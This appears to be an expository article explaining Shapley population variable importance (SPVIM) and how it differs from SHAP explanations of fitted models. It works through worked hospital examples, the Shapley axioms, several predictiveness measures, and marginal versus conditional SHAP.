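# Shapley population variable importance and how it differs from Shapley explanations of fitted models

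## Two questions about the importance of a variable, and the Shapley value

Variable importance measures how much each input contributes to a prediction. Statisticians and machine-learning researchers have proposed dozens of ways to measure it. Two of them, the Shapley population variable importance measure (SPVIM) and SHAP, use a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a team's earnings among its members. SPVIM describes a population, while SHAP describes the predictions of one fitted model, so they are less alike than the shared formula suggests.

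Shapley explanations of a fitted model and Shapley population variable importance answer different questions. The model question is which variables a given model uses. An auditor checking a bank's credit-scoring system wants to know that, and so does a doctor who wonders why a warning system flagged a patient. The population question is which variables carry information about the outcome, whatever model is fitted. Williamson and Feng (2020), in *Efficient nonparametric statistical inference on population feature importance using Shapley values*, give the example of hospital administrators deciding which measurements to collect for predicting how patients will fare. They add that researchers have used answers to the model question as a convenient proxy for answers to the population question, and that the two can differ substantially. Williamson, Gilbert and colleagues (2021), in *A general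 framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance*, explain that a variable of great predictive value can look unimportant because it plays a minimal role in the algorithm under study.

Papers use different terms for these two kinds of importance. *Bridging extrinsic and intrinsic variable importance* (Zhao and Williamson, 2026) calls importance in a fitted model "extrinsic" and importance in the population "intrinsic". Neither is causal importance, which *Variable importance and explainable AI* (Owen, 2022) lists as a separate meaning of the word, because a variable can predict an outcome very well without affecting it.

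Suppose two hospitals each build a model to predict how long a patient will stay. Both record creatinine and urea, two waste products in the blood that tend to rise together when the kidneys fail. One hospital's model uses creatinine and ignores urea, and the other's does the reverse. Since the two measurements move together, the models can be equally accurate. One question about importance is which variables a model uses, and for the first hospital's model the answer is creatinine alone. Another is which variables carry information about length of stay among these patients. Both do, and they do so equally if the situation is symmetric.

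Real models often have nearly the same accuracy but quite different inputs, which the statistician Leo Breiman named the Rashomon effect in 2001. *Machine Learning and Radiogenomics* gives an example from breast cancer, in which four of five gene-expression models agreed significantly about patients' prognosis although their inputs were very different. *The impact of feature combinations on machine learning models* reports that intensive-care models with different sets of inputs performed comparably, and that an input's weight and rank changed with the other inputs in the set. Models offered the same inputs can also rank them differently. *Machine Learning Approaches for Hospital Acquired Pressure Injuries* compares three models that predict which patients develop pressure sores. Their importance rankings correlated strongly overall, but poor nutrition and moisture ranked high only in the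 logistic regression, while smoking was more important in the two tree-based models.

### Populations, prediction functions and two ways to score them

The *population* is the joint distribution $P$ of the inputs $X = (X_1, \dots, X_p)$ and the outcome $Y$. In the hospital example, it describes all the patients who might come in and how common each kind is. A *sample* is a finite number of independent draws from $P$, such as last year's records. A *prediction function* $f$ is any rule that turns inputs into a prediction $f(X)$, and a *fitted model* is a prediction function chosen using a sample.

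One prediction function has a special place. The *regression function* $\mu(x) = E[Y \mid X = x]$ gives the average outcome among all members of the population whose inputs equal $x$. No other function of the inputs has a smaller mean squared error, because for any $f$

$$E\{Y - f(X)\}^2 = E\{Y - \mu(X)\}^2 + E\{\mu(X) - f(X)\}^2 .$$

The first term on the right is noise that no function of $X$ can remove. The second is the extra error from using $f$ instead of $\mu$, and it is zero only when $f$ and $\mu$ agree everywhere except possibly on a set of inputs that has probability zero.

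Mean squared error comes in awkward units, days squared in the case of a hospital stay. *R-squared* rescales it by the variance of the outcome:

$$R^2(f, P) = 1 - \frac{E\{Y - f(X)\}^2}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)} .$$

A function that predicts the population average for everybody scores 0, a perfect one scores 1, and one that does worse than predicting the average scores below 0. For a yes-or-no outcome, such as death in hospital, one can instead use *classification accuracy*, the probability that the prediction equals the outcome. The most accurate rule predicts "yes" exactly when $\mu(x)$, which is now the probability of a yes, exceeds one half.

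These two scores can disagree about whether a variable has any importance. For example, a blood test might split patients into equal halves, one with a 10% risk of death and the other with a 40% risk. Without the test, the best guess for every patient is survival, which is right 75% of the time. The best guess is the same with the test, so accuracy stays at 75%, but R-squared rises from 0 to 0.12.

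For the two hospitals, let $X_1$ be creatinine and $X_2$ be urea. Both are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9. Let the length of stay, in days above or below the average, be $Y = X_1 + X_2 + \varepsilon$, where the noise $\varepsilon$ is independent of both measurements and has mean 0 and variance 1.2. The variance of $Y$ is then $1 + 1 + 2(0.9) + 1.2 = 5$. The regression function, $X_1 + X_2$, has a mean squared error of 1.2 and an R-squared of 0.76.

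A model restricted to creatinine can do nearly as well. Given creatinine, the average urea is $0.9X_1$, so the best such model predicts $1.9X_1$. It misses only the part of urea that cannot be predicted from creatinine, which has variance $1 - 0.81 = 0.19$. Its mean squared error is 1.39 and its R-squared is 0.722. The best urea model, $1.9X_2$, has the same score. If the correlation were 0.99, either single-measurement model would reach an R-squared of 0.764 against a maximum of 0.768, a gap that might not be detectable in a sample of ordinary size.

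Evaluating the creatinine model on more patients would not help an analyst who mistakes a variable's importance in that model for its importance in the population. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen (2026), in *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models*, separate three quantities: a variable's importance in the population, its importance in a fitted model evaluated on the whole population, and the estimate of the latter from a finite number of cases. They call the difference between the first two model error. A million more patients would shrink the estimation error but not the model error, so the analyst would get a more precise estimate of urea's importance in the model, which is still zero.

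Zhao and Williamson study measures that compare predictions made with and without a variable. They show that under squared error, the fitted-model answer exceeds the population answer by the excess error of the fitted model without the variable minus the excess error of the fitted model with it. Excess error is error beyond that of the best possible function of the same inputs. The two answers therefore converge as both models approach the best possible.

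### The Shapley value

Neither question is precise until we decide how to divide credit among variables that overlap or work together. For example, creatinine raises R-squared by 0.722 on its own but by only 0.038 when added to a model that already includes urea, and both numbers are correct. Shapley's formula divides the credit by averaging such gains.

The formula comes from cooperative game theory, which studies groups whose earnings depend on who takes part. The participants are *players*, any group of them is a *coalition*, and a *payoff function* $v$ assigns to each coalition $s$ the amount $v(s)$ it can earn on its own. A player's *marginal contribution* to a coalition is the increase in payoff when the player joins. Since that increase depends on who is already there, Shapley imagined the players entering a room one at a time, with all orders equally likely. A player's *Shapley value*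 is their average marginal contribution on entering. *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967) describes it as a player's expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random.

Owen gives a game with three players that one can work through by hand. Each of A, B and C alone earns 4 million dollars. Together A and B earn 9 million, A and C earn 10 million, B and C earn 11 million, and all three earn 15 million. There are six orders of arrival, with these marginal contributions in millions:

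| Order of arrival | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| A, C, B | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| B, A, C | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| B, C, A | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| C, A, B | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| C, B, A | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| **Average** | **4.5** | **5.0** | **5.5** |

In the fourth row, for instance, B arrives first and earns 4, C raises the total from 4 to 11, and A raises it from 11 to 15. Every row adds up to 15, so the averages do too.

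Listing orders is wasteful, because a player's marginal contribution depends only on which players came before and not on their sequence. Grouping the orders accordingly gives the usual formula. With $p$ players, of whom $N$ is the full set, the Shapley value of player $j$ is

$$\phi_j = \sum_{s \subseteq N \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|s|!\,(p - |s| - 1)!}{p!}\,\bigl( v(s \cup \{j\}) - v(s) \bigr),$$

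where $|s|$ is the number of players in $s$. The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of $s$ arrive before $j$: there are $|s|!$ ways to order those who come earlier, $(p-|s|-1)!$ ways to order those who come later, and $p!$ orders in all. For three players the weights are 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 for each coalition of one and 1/3 for the coalition of the two others. Player A therefore gets $4/3 + (5 + 6)/6 + 4/3 = 4.5$, as before.

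The same weight can be written as $\frac{1}{p}\binom{p-1}{|s|}^{-1}$, so each coalition size from 0 to $p-1$ receives a total weight of $1/p$, split equally among the coalitions of that size. With ten players, the empty coalition has a weight of 1/10, while each of the 126 coalitions of four has a weight of 1/1260. Very small and very large coalitions each have a relatively large weight because there are so few of them.

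Shapley's own example of a market in gloves is closer to the hospitals' problem. Two players own one right glove each, a third owns a left glove, and a complete pair sells for a dollar. The owner of a right glove adds value only when they arrive after the left glove and before the other right glove, which happens in one of the six possible orders. Each right glove's owner therefore gets 1/6 of a dollar, and the left glove's owner gets 2/3. A competitive market would price the right gloves at zero because there is one too many, but the Shapley value gives their owners a little because each completes the pair in some orders. Two measurements that can substitute for each other are much like the two right gloves.

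### What the axioms settle, and what they leave open

Why average over orders and not in some other way? The standard justification is a list of axioms, conditions that any fair division ought to meet:

- **Efficiency.** The shares add up to the payoff of the full coalition, less the payoff of the empty one if that is not zero.
- **Symmetry.** Two players who add the same amount to every coalition that contains neither of them receive the same share.
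- **Null player.** A player who adds nothing to any coalition receives nothing.
- **Linearity.** If one payoff function is the sum of two others, each player's share is the sum of the shares in those two games, and multiplying all payoffs by a constant multiplies all shares by it.

Shapley proved that only one rule satisfies them all. Sarpong and Commey (2026) give a short argument in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. Consider a game that assigns 1 to every coalition containing all of a group $T$ and 0 to all others. Players outside $T$ are null players and get nothing. Players in $T$ are interchangeable, so by symmetry and efficiency each gets $1/|T|$. Any payoff function with $v(\emptyset) = 0$ is a unique weighted sum of such games, so linearity determines every player's share.

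Owen's game, for example, splits into 4 for each player alone, an extra 1 for the pair A and B, 2 for A and C, 3 for B and C, and $-3$ for the trio, because the trio's value of 15 is three less than the sum of the other pieces. Dividing each piece equally among its members gives A $4 + 1/2 + 2/2 - 3/3 = 4.5$.

Serrano (2007), in *Cooperative Games*, regards additivity, the main part of linearity, as mostly a mathematical convenience with little claim to fairness. But the Shapley value can be derived without it. The economist H. Peyton Young showed in 1985 that if we replace both additivity and the null-player axiom with the requirement that a player's share depend only on that player's marginal contributions, the Shapley value is still the only rule that satisfies the axioms.

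Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, doubt that the Shapley axioms suit statistical models. They question why a variable's importance should depend on every possible submodel, and why importance should add up when variables interact. They also ask what a Shapley value of 7.2 means. Such a value is hardest to interpret when the payoff has no natural scale. If the payoff is R-squared, a Shapley value of 0.1 means that adding the variable raises R-squared by 0.1 on average across submodels. The objection about submodels is harder to dismiss, because an administrator who will certainly keep measuring urea may have no use for knowing what creatinine would add without it.

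A more basic limitation is that the axioms constrain only how to divide the payoffs, not how to define them. As Owen writes, "Given the value function, Shapley does the rest." Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier (2025) conclude in *Beyond Shapley Values* that no rule of division can repair a badly chosen payoff, and they call the choice of payoff the most significant decision in the process.

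Treating the two measurements from the hospital example as players shows how much their Shapley values depend on the choice of payoff. One possible payoff for a set of measurements is the highest R-squared that any prediction function can reach with them. Another is the R-squared of the creatinine model after replacing the measurements outside the set with their averages.

| Measurements present | Highest R-squared possible | R-squared of the creatinine model |
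|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Creatinine | 0.722 | 0.722 |
| Urea | 0.722 | 0 |
| Both | 0.760 | 0.722 |
| **Shapley value of creatinine** | **0.380** | **0.722** |
| **Shapley value of urea** | **0.380** | **0** |

Both columns satisfy all four axioms. In the left-hand column, symmetry requires an equal split, while in the right-hand column, urea is a null player and must get zero. SPVIM uses the kind of payoff shown in the left-hand column. SHAP takes its payoffs from a fitted model, as in the right-hand column, but uses the model's individual predictions rather than its R-squared.

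## The population measure: best achievable prediction as the payoff

SPVIM divides the score of the best achievable prediction among the variables. In the hospital example, it gives creatinine and urea 0.38 each. Williamson and Feng extended this idea to almost any way of scoring predictions and named the measure.

### The definition

We first choose a *predictiveness measure* $V(f, P)$, such as R-squared, to score how well a prediction function $f$ predicts the outcome in the population $P$. Higher scores are better.

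Now take a set $s$ of variables and consider every prediction function that uses only those variables. Such a function makes the same prediction for any two patients who agree on the variables in $s$, however much they differ otherwise. Write $\mathcal{F}_s$ for the collection of all these functions. The one with the highest predictiveness is the *oracle prediction function* $f_s$, and its score is the *oracle predictiveness* of the set:

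$$v(s) = V(f_s, P) = \max_{f \in \mathcal{F}_s} V(f, P) .$$

The function $f_s$ is called an oracle because only someone who knew the whole population could write it down, so in practice researchers have to estimate it from a sample. The empty set also has an oracle. With no variables, every patient must get the same prediction, and $v(\emptyset)$ is the best score that a constant prediction can reach.

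The SPVIM of variable $X_j$ is its Shapley value when $v(s)$ is the payoff of each set. With $p$ variables, of which $N$ is the full set,

$$\psi_j = \sum_{s \subseteq N \setminus \{j\}} \frac{1}{p}\binom{p-1}{|s|}^{-1} \bigl\{ v(s \cup \{j\}) - v(s) \bigr\} .$$

The Shapley population importance of $X_j$ is the average gain in the best achievable score from adding $X_j$ to a set of other variables. It does not depend on a fitted model, so two analysts who use different algorithms on the same data are estimating the same number, though their estimates may differ.

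The oracle for a smaller set of variables generally differs from the full oracle with the other inputs blanked out. The best function of both hospital measurements is $X_1 + X_2$. Blanking out urea would leave $X_1$, but the best function of creatinine alone is $1.9X_1$, which gives creatinine extra weight because it also predicts the missing urea.

### A variable and its proxy

Suppose $X_1$ is a laboratory test and $X_2$ is a quicker bedside test for the same substance. Both are standard normal, and their correlation is 0.8. The outcome is $Y = X_1 + \varepsilon$, where the noise $\varepsilon$ has variance 1 and is independent of both tests. The bedside test therefore predicts the outcome only because it is correlated with the laboratory test.

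The variance of $Y$ is 2. With no variables, the best prediction is the average, and R-squared is 0. With $X_1$, only the noise remains, so R-squared is $1 - 1/2 = 0.5$. With $X_2$, the best prediction is $0.8X_2$, which has variance 0.64, so R-squared is $0.64/2 = 0.32$. With both tests, R-squared is still 0.5, because the bedside test adds nothing once the laboratory result is known.

Each variable has two gains to average, one from arriving first and one from arriving second:

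$$\psi_1 = \tfrac12(0.5 - 0) + \tfrac12(0.5 - 0.32) = 0.34, \qquad \psi_2 = \tfrac12(0.32 - 0) + \tfrac12(0.5 - 0.5) = 0.16 .$$

The laboratory test gets about two thirds of the credit and the bedside test gets the rest. Leave-one-covariate-out importance (LOCO), which measures only the loss from removing one variable from the full set, would be 0.18 for the laboratory test and zero for the bedside test.

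Cho and Joseph (2026), in *Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects*, think the bedside test should get no credit. They use almost the same example, without the noise, and call it undesirable for a variable absent from the formula for the outcome to receive credit for its correlation with one that is present. But a hospital that has only the bedside test can still explain 32% of the variance, so it would be odd to say the test carries no information. The two views differ because Cho and Joseph want to know which variables are active in the relationship, while SPVIM measures how much each variable can contribute to prediction.

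### Why the values are never negative, and what they add up to

The prediction functions that can use $X_j$ and the variables in $s$ include every function that uses only the variables in $s$, because a function can ignore $X_j$. The maximum over this larger collection is therefore at least as high, so the gain $v(s \cup \{j\}) - v(s)$ cannot be negative. SPVIM is an average of such gains, so it cannot be negative either.

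The weights in that average are all positive, so SPVIM is zero only if every gain is zero. A variable that is useless alone may still have a positive SPVIM. For example, let $Y = X_1 X_2 + \varepsilon$, where $X_1$ and $X_2$ are now independent standard normal variables and the noise has variance 1. Knowing $X_1$ alone does not help, because $X_2$ has mean zero and the average outcome is therefore zero whatever $X_1$ is. The same is true of $X_2$. Together they reach an R-squared of 0.5, so each has an SPVIM of 0.25, even though screening the variables one at a time would discard both.

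By the efficiency axiom, the values add up to $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$. In the example of the two tests, 0.34 and 0.16 add up to the 0.5 achievable with both.

Subtracting $v(\emptyset)$ matters when a prediction made without any variables scores above zero. *Variable Importance in Generalized Linear Models* (Acemoglu, Kleiber and Urban, 2026) discusses this for regression models, where some software uses the log-likelihood as the payoff. The log-likelihood of a model without variables is generally not zero, so the Shapley values do not add up to the log-likelihood of the full model. They still rank the variables correctly, but dividing one of them by the full model's log-likelihood does not give that variable's share. In most applications the log-likelihood also has no known upper limit, so a variable can have a large Shapley value in a model that fits badly. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore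 recommend payoffs that start at 0 and cannot exceed 1.

R-squared meets both conditions, so an analyst can report importance in two ways. The laboratory test accounts for 34% of the variance of the outcome, and for 68% of the variance that the two tests together can predict. The second figure doesn't measure how predictable the outcome is. It would still be 68% if the noise were a hundred times larger, even though the tests would then be nearly useless for predicting the outcome.

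### From averaged R-squared to Shapley effects

Statisticians were computing Shapley values of this kind before they recognized them as Shapley values. In 1980, Richard Lindeman, Peter Merenda and Ruth Gold proposed measuring a variable's importance in a linear regression by the increase in R-squared when it enters the model, averaged over all orders of entry. The method is now called LMG, after their initials. According to Acemoglu and colleagues, it attracted little attention at first, presumably because a model with ten variables requires 1,024 regressions. Other researchers rediscovered it under the names "averaging over orderings", "hierarchical partitioning" and "dominance analysis". In 1992, John Stufken pointed out that hierarchical partitioning produces the Shapley value.

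LMG gives each set of variables the R-squared of the best *linear* function of them. SPVIM allows any function, which matters when the relationship is curved. For example, both fever and a dangerously low body temperature are bad signs. If $X$ is a standard normal variable and $Y = X^2 + \varepsilon$ with noise of variance 2, the best straight line is flat and has an R-squared of 0, while the oracle $X^2$ reaches 0.5. For the laboratory and bedside tests, the oracles are linear, so a population version of LMG gives the same 0.34 and 0.16.

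A second line of work came from global sensitivity analysis, which studies how the uncertain inputs of a known function, usually a computer simulation, affect its output. Its standard tools are the Sobol' indices, which divide the variance of the output among the inputs and their interactions. This works well when the inputs are independent. Owen and Prieur (2016), in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, point out that the usual extension to dependent inputs does not exist for correlated normal variables, among many other cases, and that it can give an input negative importance. An input that the function ignores, which has zero importance, would then rank above one that the function depends on.

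Owen had proposed a Shapley value for independent inputs in 2014, and Eunhye Song and colleagues recommended it for dependent ones in 2016 under the name *Shapley effects*. The payoff of a set of inputs is the variance they explain,

$$\mathrm{val}(s) = \mathrm{Var}\bigl( E[f(X) \mid X_s] \bigr),$$

where $f$ is the known function and $X_s$ are the inputs in the set. When the inputs are independent, an input's Shapley effect is the variance it explains alone plus an equal share of the variance of each interaction that it takes part in. Dependence removes that simple reading, but the Shapley effect still exists and is still never negative.

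Owen and Prieur also show that the values stay the same if we change an input's units, take its logarithm, or apply any other transformation that can be undone, because the transformed input carries the same information. They illustrate this with the function $10^6 x_1 + x_2$, where $x_1$ is always exactly a million times $x_2$. The two inputs have equal Shapley effects because either one determines the other and hence the output, even though $x_1$ has the larger coefficient and the larger variance. SPVIM has the same property, because an unrestricted oracle can undo the transformation.

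When the predictiveness measure is R-squared, the SPVIM is exactly the Shapley effect of the regression function divided by the variance of the outcome. For the function $f(X) = X_1$ and a correlation of $\rho$ between the two inputs, Owen and Prieur find Shapley effects of $1 - \rho^2/2$ and $\rho^2/2$. With $\rho = 0.8$ these are 0.68 and 0.32, and dividing by the outcome's variance of 2 gives 0.34 and 0.16 again. Owen and Prieur also suggest treating the noise in a linear regression as one more input. Here the noise would get the remaining 0.5, bringing the total to 1.

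The last step was to replace variance explained with any predictiveness measure. Williamson's 2019 doctoral dissertation, *A unified approach to model-agnostic variable importance*, has a chapter on Shapley values for population importance, and the paper with Feng followed in 2020. That same year, in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee reached a similar quantity by starting instead with a model trained on all the variables and examining how well it performs with access to only some of them. Williamson and Feng interpret SPVIM as the ideal target of that work.

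### Four ways to score a prediction

Under this definition, the analyst chooses $V$. Williamson and colleagues work out the oracles for R-squared, deviance, classification accuracy and the area under the ROC curve. All four oracles depend on the regression function for the variables in $s$, $\mu_s(x) = E[Y \mid X_s = x_s]$.

For R-squared, the oracle is $\mu_s$, and the oracle predictiveness simplifies to $v(s) = \mathrm{Var}(\mu_s(X))/\mathrm{Var}(Y)$, the share of the outcome's variance that the set can explain.

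The other three measures are for outcomes that are either 0 or 1, so that $\mu_s(x)$ is the probability of a 1. Let $\pi$ be the overall proportion of ones. *Deviance* scores predicted probabilities by their logarithms:

$$V(f, P) = 1 - \frac{E\bigl[ Y \log f(X) + (1 - Y)\log\{1 - f(X)\} \bigr]}{\pi \log \pi + (1 - \pi)\log(1 - \pi)} .$$

Predicting $\pi$ for everybody scores 0, and predicting every outcome correctly with certainty scores 1. The measure penalizes confident mistakes heavily. If the event does not happen, a predicted probability of 0.99 scores −4.6 before rescaling, whereas a prediction of 0.5 scores only −0.69. The oracle is again $\mu_s$, because if we predict $q$ for everyone whose true probability is $m$, their average score, $m \log q + (1-m)\log(1-q)$, is highest at $q = m$. Econometricians know this measure as McFadden's R-squared, and Acemoglu and colleagues recommend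 a generalization of it that also covers counts and other kinds of outcome.

For *classification accuracy*, $V(f, P) = P\{Y = f(X)\}$. Among people whose outcome is 1 with probability $m$, predicting 1 is right with probability $m$ and predicting 0 with probability $1 - m$. The oracle therefore predicts 1 if $\mu_s(x)$ exceeds one half and 0 otherwise. Without any variables, it predicts the more common outcome for everybody, so $v(\emptyset)$ is the larger of $\pi$ and $1 - \pi$.

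The *area under the ROC curve* (AUC) measures how well a prediction function ranks people. Draw one person at random from those with outcome 0 and another from those with outcome 1. The AUC is the probability that the second has the higher prediction,

$$V(f, P) = P\{ f(X) < f(X') \mid Y = 0,\ Y' = 1 \},$$

with ties counting as half. A constant prediction ties every time and scores 0.5. The oracle is $\mu_s$, or any increasing transformation of it, since only the ranking matters. The proof uses a classical result on statistical tests, the Neyman–Pearson lemma. Suppose a doctor flags everybody whose prediction lies above some cutoff. Among all rules with the same rate of false alarms, flagging the people with the highest $\mu_s$ catches the most true cases. The AUC averages the proportion of true cases caught over all rates of false alarms, so a ranking that is best at every rate also has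 the highest AUC.

In practice this means that an analyst can estimate one regression function for each set of variables and score it in all four ways.

### The score changes the answer

To compare the four measures on the laboratory and bedside tests, suppose we record only whether the outcome $Y$ is above zero, coded as 1 if it is and 0 if not. Half of the patients then have a 1, and the best achievable scores are as follows.

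| Measure | No tests | Laboratory | Bedside | Both | SPVIM, laboratory | SPVIM, bedside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-squared | 0 | 0.333 | 0.207 | 0.333 | 0.230 | 0.104 |
| Deviance | 0 | 0.279 | 0.165 | 0.279 | 0.196 | 0.082 |
| Accuracy | 0.5 | 0.750 | 0.691 | 0.750 | 0.154 | 0.096 |
| AUC | 0.5 | 0.833 | 0.762 | 0.833 | 0.202 | 0.131 |

The laboratory test is more important under every measure, but the bedside test's share of the total ranges from 30% under deviance to 39% under AUC. Recording the outcome in less detail also lowered the R-squared values, from 0.34 and 0.16 to 0.23 and 0.10. An SPVIM therefore depends on the outcome and the score, so it makes little sense to compare an importance of 0.2 in one study with 0.2 in another that used a different measure.

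The choice can also reverse a ranking. In the earlier blood test example, suppose $Y = 1$ means survival, so the probability of survival is 0.6 with one test result and 0.9 with the other. A second test, a genetic one, identifies a small group of patients in great danger. Overall survival is 75% in both cases. Each test is considered as the only variable, so its SPVIM is the best score with the test minus the best score without it.

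| | Blood test | Genetic test |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a bad result | 50% | 10% |
| Survival after a bad result | 60% | 30% |
| Survival after a good result | 90% | 80% |
| **Importance by R-squared** | **0.12** | **0.12** |
| **Importance by deviance** | **0.113** | **0.090** |
| **Importance by accuracy** | **0** | **0.04** |
| **Importance by AUC** | **0.20** | **0.12** |

The R-squared of the blood test is the variance of its two predictions, $0.15^2 = 0.0225$, divided by the variance of the outcome, $0.75 \times 0.25 = 0.1875$. Its importance by accuracy is zero because it never changes the best guess. The genetic test changes that guess from survival to death for one patient in ten, which raises accuracy from 0.75 to 0.79. The blood test is more important by AUC because it separates many more pairs of patients.

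None of these answers is wrong. Accuracy is appropriate if the only decision is a yes-or-no call in which both kinds of mistake cost the same. A hospital that gives extra care to anyone with a risk of death above 20% would find the blood test very useful, and accuracy would be a poor guide to its value. An accuracy importance of zero does not mean that a variable carries no information, only that the information never moves a probability across one half. (The cutoff also causes trouble in estimation if many people have probabilities close to it.)

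Accuracy has another weakness when the outcome is rare. If 2% of patients have a complication, predicting that nobody will have one is right 98% of the time, so all the variables together can raise accuracy by at most 0.02. They can raise AUC by up to 0.5, regardless of how common the outcome is.

With real data, the rankings may be more stable than the importance values themselves. Williamson and colleagues studied 611 laboratory-made versions of HIV to find which features of the virus's outer protein predict whether the antibody VRC01 can neutralize the virus. They sorted the features into 13 groups and measured each group's importance by accuracy and by AUC. The same five groups ranked highest under both measures, including the sites where the virus attaches to human cells, but the importance values and their p-values depended greatly on the measure. They calculated each value by comparing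 predictions from a group of features and the patient's geographic region with predictions from the region alone, so the values were not SPVIMs.

### Groups of variables

To value a whole group of variables, analysts can treat each group as a single player. Williamson and Feng suggest this for the measurements from one medical device, which a hospital either buys or does not buy. Each variable must belong to exactly one group, and the Shapley formula then runs over sets of groups. The groups' values still add up to $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$.

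A group's SPVIM is generally not the sum of its members' SPVIMs. Suppose three devices report exactly the same quantity, which gives an R-squared of 0.6. Each reading has an SPVIM of 0.2. If the analyst treats two of the readings as one group, that group and the remaining reading can fully replace each other, so each gets 0.3. The pair has dropped from 0.4 to 0.3 and the remaining reading has risen from 0.2 to 0.3, although the population is the same. The grouping should therefore reflect a real choice, such as which devices to buy, and the analyst should fix it before looking at the results.

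Grouping variables also greatly reduces computation. Williamson and Feng analyze intensive-care records with 37 variables, most of which are the lowest, average or highest value of a measurement such as heart rate. Those 37 variables have about 137 billion subsets. Grouping the three summaries of each measurement would leave 15 groups, which have 32,768 subsets.

### Subpopulations

A variable may matter more for some people than for others. For a subpopulation $A$, defined by the values of the variables, Williamson and Feng score the predictions only on people in $A$:

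$$\psi_j(A) = \sum_{s \subseteq N \setminus \{j\}} \frac{1}{p}\binom{p-1}{|s|}^{-1} \bigl\{ V(f_{s \cup \{j\}}, P_A) - V(f_s, P_A) \bigr\},$$

where $P_A$ is the distribution within the subpopulation. The oracles $f_s$ are still those of the whole population. One advantage is that for accuracy, which is a simple average over people, the values for separate subpopulations average out to the overall SPVIM when we weight them by size.

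But with the same oracles, the values can be negative, because the best function for the whole population need not be the best within $A$. In the example with two tests and the original outcome $Y = X_1 + \varepsilon$, $A$ could be the roughly 20% of patients whose tests disagree, with one result above average and the other below. The best function of the bedside test in the whole population is $0.8X_2$, which predicts in the wrong direction for all of these patients. Its R-squared among them is about $-0.30$, worse than predicting the average. The bedside test's importance in the group is half of that, $-0.15$, while the laboratory test's is 0.35.

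We could instead find new oracles for the subpopulation, and then adding variables again could not make prediction worse. Which version to use depends on how the predictions will be made. The negative value is an appropriate warning for a clinic that applies one general rule to every patient, but it would mislead a clinic that knows when the two tests disagree and can use a different rule for those patients.

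Estimates become less certain as the subpopulation gets smaller. Williamson and Feng note that when the subpopulation is a single patient, the formula matches that of a SHAP value, except that the payoff is predictiveness rather than the prediction itself. They add that valid statistical inference at this level "appears difficult, if not impossible".

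## Shapley explanations of a fitted model

SHAP, short for SHapley Additive exPlanations, divides a single prediction among the inputs of the model that made it. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced the name and showed that six earlier explanation methods had the same additive form. Štrumbelj and Kononenko had proposed explaining predictions with Shapley values in 2010, but the idea became widely known only after Lundberg and Lee's paper (Jullum, Olsen and colleagues, *shapr*, 2025).

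### One prediction as the payoff

Let $f$ be a model and $x = (x_1, \dots, x_p)$ be one patient's inputs. The payoff $v_x(s)$ is the prediction we would expect from the model if we knew only the patient's inputs in the set $s$. It is the model's average prediction when no inputs are known and $f(x)$ when all of them are known. The SHAP value $\phi_j(x)$ of input $j$ is its Shapley value under this payoff.

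By the efficiency axiom, a patient's SHAP values add up to the difference between the model's prediction for that patient and its average prediction. If the model predicts a stay of nine days and its average prediction is five, the values might be +3 for creatinine, +2 for age and −1 for blood pressure. Unlike an SPVIM, a SHAP value can be negative, because learning an input's value can lower the prediction. The definition doesn't use the true outcome $Y$, so SHAP can explain wrong predictions as well as right ones.

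### Two ways to leave an input out

Most models cannot make a prediction with inputs missing, so we need a rule for filling the gaps. Write $x_s$ for the known inputs and $X_{-s}$ for the others. *Marginal SHAP* and *conditional SHAP* use these payoffs:

$$v_x^{\text{marg}}(s) = E\bigl[f(x_s, X_{-s})\bigr], \qquad v_x^{\text{cond}}(s) = E\bigl[f(X) \mid X_s = x_s\bigr] .$$

To compute the marginal version, we keep the patient's known values, take the missing ones from a randomly chosen member of the population, and average the model's predictions over many such draws. For the conditional version, we draw only from people who share the patient's known values. The two versions give the same result when the inputs are independent.

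Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional payoff, then assumed independent inputs to simplify the calculation. This assumption replaces the conditional payoff with the marginal one, so the usual calculation differs from the definition whenever inputs are correlated.

The laboratory and bedside tests illustrate the size of the difference. Their results are both standard normal with a correlation of 0.8, and the outcome is $Y = X_1 + \varepsilon$. We use the true regression function, $f(x) = x_1$, as the model so that model error does not affect the comparison.

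| Tests known | Marginal payoff | Conditional payoff |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0$ | $0$ |
| Laboratory | $x_1$ | $x_1$ |
| Bedside | $0$ | $0.8x_2$ |
| Both | $x_1$ | $x_1$ |
| **SHAP value, laboratory** | $x_1$ | $x_1 - 0.4x_2$ |
| **SHAP value, bedside** | $0$ | $0.4x_2$ |

The conditional and marginal versions differ only in the row where we know the bedside result alone, because the conditional version uses that result to predict the laboratory result and the marginal version does not.

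For a patient with a laboratory result of 0.5 and a bedside result of 2, the model predicts 0.5. Marginal SHAP attributes all of this to the laboratory test, while conditional SHAP gives 0.8 to the bedside test and −0.3 to the laboratory test. The laboratory test's value is negative, even though its result is above average and the model's prediction rises with it, because the expected prediction given only the bedside result is 1.6, and the laboratory result lowers it to 0.5.

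### Which version is right?

The main argument for the marginal version comes from Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. They distinguish a person's real attribute from the number entered into the model. Entering a different bedside result does not change the laboratory result in the next field. To measure an input's effect on the model's output, we should therefore set that input and draw the others from their overall distribution, which gives the marginal payoff. This is why many papers call marginal SHAP "interventional". The intervention changes only what is entered into the model, so it requires no knowledge of causal relationships in the patient. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) reserves the word "causal" for a different version that uses causal relationships among the inputs.

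Janzing and colleagues concluded that Lundberg and Lee were wrong in their definition of SHAP but right in their approximation of it. Janzing's group wanted to stop others from replacing that approximation with more accurate estimates of the conditional payoff. In their simplest example, two yes-or-no inputs are always equal and the model uses only the first, but conditional SHAP gives half the credit to the second.

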